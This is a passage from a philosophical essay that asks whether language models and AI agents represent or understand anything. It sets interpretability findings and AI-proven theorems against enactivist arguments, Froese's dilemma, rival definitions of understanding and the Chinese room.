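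In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Bear Häon and colleagues found patterns in the robot policies OpenVLA and π0 related to concepts such as speed and direction. Strengthening these patterns changed the robots' movements in simulation and on a real arm. This shows that some states with a recognizable meaning guide movement, but not that the policies represent the objects they handle. The arm that closed on the spot where a bottle used to be suggests that they may sometimes track places instead. Researchers could test this as in the Othello experiment, by finding a state that follows the bottle, altering it, and checking whether the arm reaches somewhere else.

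Readings of a model's inner states can also be misleading. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. As Millière and Buckner report, the probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on, so they had probably learned to detect something that only correlates with truth. Anthropic's method also has problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some of the data behind it were very noisy, and that an improved version works better partly because it discards the worst data and filters out spurious words.

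In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the pattern from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have preserved much of the information in the pattern. But training rewards only the reconstruction, so nothing directly ensures that the two copies use words the way a human reader would understand them. In tests, the descriptions did become more informative during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main case studies by other methods.

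Interpretability researchers have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into words has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for such tools is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

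Researchers can identify some states in a language model with confidence even though most of the network remains obscure, so this change of plan isn't evidence that language models lack representations. But it is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that a model understands a subject because its inner states match the subject's structure. Nobody has established such a match for most subjects and most models.

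### Whether the dispute is empirical

Some of the disagreement is clearly empirical. A given machine may or may not turn out to rely on states that stand in for absent things, which is the kind of open question Schlicht and Starzak wanted. Herbert didn't need such states, but Toto did. Experiments can also refute representationalist claims. The swap would have refuted anyone who claimed that Claude continues a Spanish text by consulting its "Spanish" pattern.

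Radical enactivists are harder to persuade because they can describe the spider experiment without mentioning content. In their description, one pattern normally accompanies text about spiders, another accompanies text about ants, and swapping them changes the output. This description includes all the facts and predicts the same results.

The impossible Othello boards make the redescription a little harder. No game ever produces these boards, so the altered pattern can't have covaried with them, yet the network predicted the right moves. A radical enactivist would have to say that the pattern has parts, that each part covaries with one square, and that the network combines them. This answer is coherent and probably correct, but it describes a structure whose parts correspond to the parts of a board and which the network uses to select moves. That is what Miłkowski means by a representation.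 It is still unclear whether such a structure can be *inaccurate* or can only fail to do what training favoured it for. Further interventions won't settle this, because both sides expect the same outcome.

Experiments could still affect radical enactivism indirectly, because Hutto and Myin's relaxed naturalism takes the sciences as they are. If engineers keep making discoveries by asking what a state is about and when it is wrong, that is some reason to take such talk literally. Nanda and colleagues made a discovery this way when they tried the labels "mine" and "yours" in place of "black" and "white". The reason is not decisive, since people also make correct predictions by asking what a thermostat "wants".

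Autonomy-based enactivists can accept all these findings, because they ask whether anything is at stake for the system. They would be interested in experiments like the one in which bacteria stop swimming towards a nutrient when researchers block its digestion. To run a similar experiment on the Othello network, researchers would first have to find some benefit the network gets from making legal moves, and then remove it.

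## Whether competence without a living body amounts to understanding

Enactivists can accept that language models and AI agents do many things well and still deny that these systems know or understand anything. A short 2024 exchange in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* showed what this denial must assume.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, which they define by abilities. A model has instrumental knowledge of something if it can give the truth when asked and can also handle a wide range of other tasks. Yildirim and Paul think models do this by inferring which task a text poses. For example, "TL;DR" on a web page usually announces a summary, so a network predicting the next word does better if it detects that a summary is due.

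*Worldly knowledge* requires more. According to Yildirim and Paul, people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they use a mental model of how objects move and respond to forces. When they asked GPT-4 about this ten times, it answered correctly every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that GPT-4 compared how plausible the phrases were given its training text, which works only for common phrases. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, but this kind of test is still good, because someone who pictures the objects will give the same answer whatever they are called.

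Yildirim and Paul think that language models might acquire some worldly knowledge through compression. A network is too small to store all its training text, so it has to find regularities, and a compact summary of what people write about falling objects might include something about how objects fall. But a text can be compressed in many ways, and they admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models find one that captures how the world works. The Othello network is their best evidence that this can happen. They also expect training to favour detail only where predicting the text often requires it. A rough model of liquids is enough to predict whether a spilled drink will run left or right, but not its exact path. A language model might therefore have a good deal of worldly knowledge about one subject and hardly any about another.

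Ryle's opponents explained know-how as knowledge of propositions. Yildirim and Paul's definition reverses this by attributing knowledge of true propositions based on abilities. Rolla and Huffermann also give success priority over truth, but they attribute success to an agent. The reply to Yildirim and Paul disputes whether a language model is an agent.

### Maps and traffic lights

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They regard language models as similar tools, which perform our tasks and give answers that are true and relevant only by our standards. They also make the stronger claim that the models don't really do anything.

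They also argue that prediction can't give anyone a grasp of what it is to *make* something happen. Imagine coloured lights on a wall that go green, yellow, red, over and over. An observer can soon predict the next colour without knowing that the lights come from a traffic light outside, or what would change them. Suppose that each colour lasts equally long, and that somebody shines a yellow torch at the wall at a random moment. If "do" marks a change that somebody brings about, the chances that the traffic light turns red next are:

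- P(red next | yellow seen) = 1
- P(red next | do(yellow)) = 1/3

An observer who has only watched the wall can't work out the second number, because the same sequence would appear if yellow light caused red light.

The argument is sound for a passive observer with no prior assumptions about causes. But unlike the lights, a model's training text includes many reports of what happened when people flipped switches, mixed chemicals or changed a line of code. A reader who has never entered a laboratory can learn what causes what from such reports. Goddu and colleagues say that children get their idea of a cause from experiencing their own *and others'* goal-directed actions, so they can't insist that all causal knowledge come from the learner's own interventions. Still, a model trained only on text has no examples in which it made the difference itself.

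### Systems that act and receive the results

Goddu and colleagues argue that Yildirim and Paul misuse the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists reserve for what people and animals learn from the connection between their actions and the outcomes, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. Reinforcement training, which rewards successful attempts, fits that description much better than next-word prediction does. An AI agent can also intervene within a single task. To test whether one line makes a program crash, it can delete the line, run the program again and put the line back.

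We can also ask whether the agent *appreciates* the connection or has merely been shaped by it. Psychologists ask the same question about rats, and Anthony Dickinson, whom Goddu and colleagues cite, helped develop a test. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing it no longer produces food. If the rat presses less than before, it must have connected pressing with that particular food, because it has had no chance to learn that pressing now leads to something bad. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit.

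The robot policies that moved the same way when researchers replaced the instruction with gibberish seem to act out of habit. An AI agent may do better. A researcher could test an agent that compiles a weekly report by mentioning that the client already has this week's figures, without telling it to stop. If the agent dropped the task, it would be acting on the task's purpose.

The traffic-light argument therefore doesn't apply to systems that learn by acting. The claim that models do nothing doesn't apply to them either, at least in the ordinary sense of "do", since an agent that deletes a file has done something to the file. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that an agent's whole loop of actions and results can make decisions, even though each step is next-word prediction. But Lin also separates competence at tasks from agency, and Goddu and colleagues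 could say that deleting a file isn't an action in the full sense because the system has no purposes of its own.

The comparison with tools also depends on the difference between living and nonliving things. A guide dog knows the way home and a map doesn't, although people use both to get there. Being useful to someone else therefore doesn't prevent a thing from knowing something, and the relevant difference must be that the dog has a life of its own. Goddu and colleagues add that a model of something never becomes the thing it models. This is true of storms, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like a storm or a calculation. So for systems that act, nearly all of the reply depends on the theory that only self-maintaining systems have purposes.

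### Froese's dilemma

Tom Froese, himself an enactivist, thinks that theory is now in difficulty. Froese's *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, forthcoming in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, starts from the observation that language models have a linguistic competence that enactive theories had long declared impossible without the perspective of a living being. The problem can be put as four claims that can't all be true:

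1. Such linguistic competence requires sense-making.
2. Sense-making requires a living body.
3. Language models have this competence.
4. Language models have no living body.

Froese accepts the last two claims, so either the models make sense of things without being alive, or their kind of competence doesn't require sense-making. Birhane and McGann avoid this dilemma by denying the third claim, since they count bodily participation as part of linguistic ability. But this doesn't explain how the models do everything else so well.

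Froese chooses the first option, although he co-wrote the paper by Durt and colleagues that explained the models' fluency without crediting them with understanding. One of his reasons concerns *relevance*, the ability to pick out what matters in a situation. Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser maintained in 2024 that no AI system comes close to it. Froese thinks this position gets much of its force from the failures of earlier AI. For decades, programs mishandled facts that everybody knows. One test used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and asked what "it" refers to. Anyone who has packed a suitcase can answer, and can see that changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

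Barandiaran and Almendros describe how such failures supported a kind of ceasefire between minds and machines. People conceded chess and other tasks with fixed rules to machines, while common sense and open conversation supposedly depended on bodily skills that no program could capture. Language models have since made the tests of common sense obsolete. Froese concludes that it has become harder to call these models categorically mindless. That seems right for anyone who treated the old failures as evidence that machines lack minds. It has less force against those who denied machines a mind because nothing is at stake for a machine, since passing a test of common sense doesn't change that.

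His other reason is that the second option would damage enactivism. Frank, Thompson and Gleiser say that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience. If competent speech never needed sense-making, it is unclear what lived experience contributes when people speak. This worry is real but overstated. A pocket calculator does sums without experiencing anything, but it doesn't follow that a child's experience contributes nothing when the child does sums. There may be two ways of getting the same result. Enactivists would still have to withdraw the claim that only a sense-maker could speak competently, and explain what else experience is good for.

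The first option would require enactivists to give up more. A deployed language model doesn't regulate anything to keep itself going, so enactivists would need another definition of sense-making that includes it, and without precariousness they would lose their explanation of why anything matters to an organism. Froese calls the models a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a "technologically-mediated embodiment", and invites enactivists to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. But an unusual body isn't enough by itself. Barandiaran and Almendros also attribute several kinds of embodiment to language models, in their training texts, their interfaces and the energy-intensive computers that run them, and still deny that they are autonomous agents.

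The second option becomes more attractive if we amend it slightly to say that competent speech does require sense-making, but that the sense-making can be other people's. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, distinguishes the context in which people use language from *co-text*, the text surrounding a passage. A language model works only with co-text. This compensates remarkably well for the missing context, because the patterns in co-text come from people who were making sense of their situations when they wrote. For example, if a user complains that the kitchen is freezing, a model can suggest closing the window even though it has never felt cold.

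The amendment lets enactivists hold that language originates in lived experience without attributing such experience to models. But they can then no longer infer from competent speech that the speaker is making sense of anything, as people normally do with each other. Like the earlier appeal to human patterns, the amendment also explains less about skills that an agent learned from its own attempts.

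### Ways of defining understanding

A system could be competent, or even a sense-maker, without *understanding* a given subject. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, compare two main definitions of understanding with the help of two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores a list of past observations. EQUATION computes

d = ½gt²

where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because its formula ignores air resistance. If understanding is an ability and the test measures it, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If understanding is a matter of what a system has inside, EQUATION does, because it contains the way distance depends on time.

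The philosopher James Woodward's view, which Chen and colleagues also describe, brings the two definitions closer together. He ties understanding to being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Ignoring air resistance, an object falls 19.6 metres in two seconds on Earth. EQUATION can work out that it would fall about 3.2 metres on the Moon if given a smaller value of *g*, but LOOK-UP has no such value to change. Someone who defines understanding as an ability can add such questions to the test, and LOOK-UP will then fail it. The two definitions would then rarely lead to different conclusions about a system, although people who define understanding as an ability would regard the inner structure as its cause, while the others would regard that structure as understanding itself.

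Chen and colleagues list two further requirements that one could add to either definition. The first is the right history, such as having learned about the subject through some real connection with it. The second is conscious experience. A person may know that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth but feel they properly understand this only when they see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Philosophers disagree about whether such experience is part of understanding or a pleasant feeling that accompanies it.

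The enactivists' lived sense-making doesn't match any of these definitions, because it depends on what a system has to lose. This is a problem if it is meant to define understanding. A patient with a rare disease has a lot at stake but may not understand the disease, while the doctor understands it without having it. An enactivist can reply that the patient understands something the doctor doesn't, which is what it means to live with the disease. That is plausible, but it suggests that "understanding" covers more than one thing.

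| Understanding as | Frog catching flies | Patient with a rare disease | AI agent repairing a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes, within limits | No | Often |
| Grasp of structure | Unclear | No | Partly, and hard to establish |
| Lived sense-making | Yes, for autonomy-based enactivists | Yes | No, unless Froese is right |

Chen and colleagues leave room for several kinds of understanding that can diverge. *On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof 2025) draws on Wittgenstein to defend a pluralist view of concepts and applies it to talk of understanding in generative AI. The view is not meant to be relativist, and it needn't be. Once someone specifies the kind of understanding and whether they mean a bare model, a model with tools, or a model and its user together, evidence can often settle whether that understanding is present. A hospital that wants to know whether a system understands drug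 doses should ask how the system handles unusual patients, and doesn't need to know whether it cares about them.

### The Chinese room and its size

John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that a system can perform competently without understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives messages in Chinese and follows a book of instructions to work out which characters to send back. The replies are so good that people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Since the person carries out the whole program and understands none of the conversation, Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

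A common reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still not understand a word of Chinese.

Critics object that the story is misleading about scale. If a language model uses each of its 100 billion weights in a multiplication for every word it produces, a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds without sleeping would need more than 30,000 years to finish the first word. Nobody could memorize such a book or picture the whole process, so the feeling that it couldn't involve understanding is poor evidence. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle's reader to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves.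 The waving does produce such waves, but their frequency is far too low to see.

This objection weakens Searle's argument but does not show that a large enough room would understand, because a longer book might just be a longer list of stored answers. Size matters only if it allows the kind of structure that EQUATION has and LOOK-UP lacks, and a person turning the pages could not tell whether the book has that structure.

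Enactivists shouldn't rely on the Chinese room too heavily either, because the person in it is alive and still doesn't understand Chinese. This seems to be because the messages have no connection to the person's life. If one message meant that lunch was at the door and another that the building was on fire, the person would soon pick up some Chinese. Enactivists would say this is because food and fire matter to the person. A representationalist would say it is because the characters are now connected to the things they stand for, and that hunger and fear only supply the motive to notice the connection.

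### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the hardest case for those who deny that machines understand anything. In 2026, AI systems found proofs that settled famous open problems. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it that November with the company's model Claude. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some of the earlier arguments have little force here. The systems can't have looked up the proofs, because nobody had found them before. People chose the problems and the axioms, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its readers like it. The argument about traffic lights doesn't apply, since nobody can intervene on a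 prime number.

Although a checker helps by rejecting failed attempts, a machine that searched blindly would almost never find a long proof. If each step allowed only ten options, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ ways to write a proof of a hundred steps. Something has to select the promising steps, and when people do this we call it mathematical insight. This is a difficulty for the view that the systems search without understanding, as evolution produced eyes without understanding optics. A sceptic could still reasonably ask for more evidence, such as whether the system can tell which step would fail without a certain assumption, or whether the method would work on a related problem. A system that answered such questions well would meet Woodward's standard.

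Goddu and colleagues could instead say that mathematicians have acquired a powerful instrument, and that any understanding belongs to the mathematicians. This works as long as somebody follows the proof. If the proof is too long for anyone to read, then either the machine understands why the theorem is true or nobody does. It could be that nobody does. People can know *that* a theorem is true because a reliable checker has approved the proof, without understanding *why*. But anyone who says that nobody understands has to explain why repeatedly choosing the right steps gave the machine no grasp of the reasons.

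The most consistent enactivist answer is that the theorem doesn't matter to the machine. People worked on the Riemann hypothesis because they cared about it, whereas a system would have worked just as readily on a pointless problem. This is probably true of existing systems, but it concerns caring more than understanding. Enactivists who give this answer also accept Froese's second option for one of the most demanding things people do. They would then have to be careful about relevance, because a system can't find a proof without picking out the few known results that bear on the next step. It therefore responds to what is relevant to a goal, though enactivists could still maintain that nothing is relevant to its *life*.

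### What follows for moral status

Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake how others treat it. Many philosophers base moral status on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding and sense-making are different properties, and neither seems to settle whether something has moral status. A newborn baby's pain matters even though the baby understands very little, and a system might prove theorems without feeling anything. Autonomy-based enactivists count bacteria as sense-makers, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to kill them.

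Evidence that a system has one property is not automatically evidence that it has another. Lin warns against treating a fluent style as a sign of beliefs, desires or moral standing. Similarly, mathematical ability might justify saying that a system understands number theory, but it is not direct evidence that the system can suffer. A lack of understanding would not prove that a system isn't sentient either. Barandiaran and Almendros think we have to find out what these systems are, and reject the view that moral treatment is merely a matter of social convention.

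Enactivists have a particular reason to keep the three properties apart, because many of them closely associate sense-making with a felt concern for one's own existence. If Froese is right that language models are a new kind of sense-maker, this association might suggest that the models also feel something. But Froese leaves open which features of sense-making are universal, and felt concern may be unique to living things.
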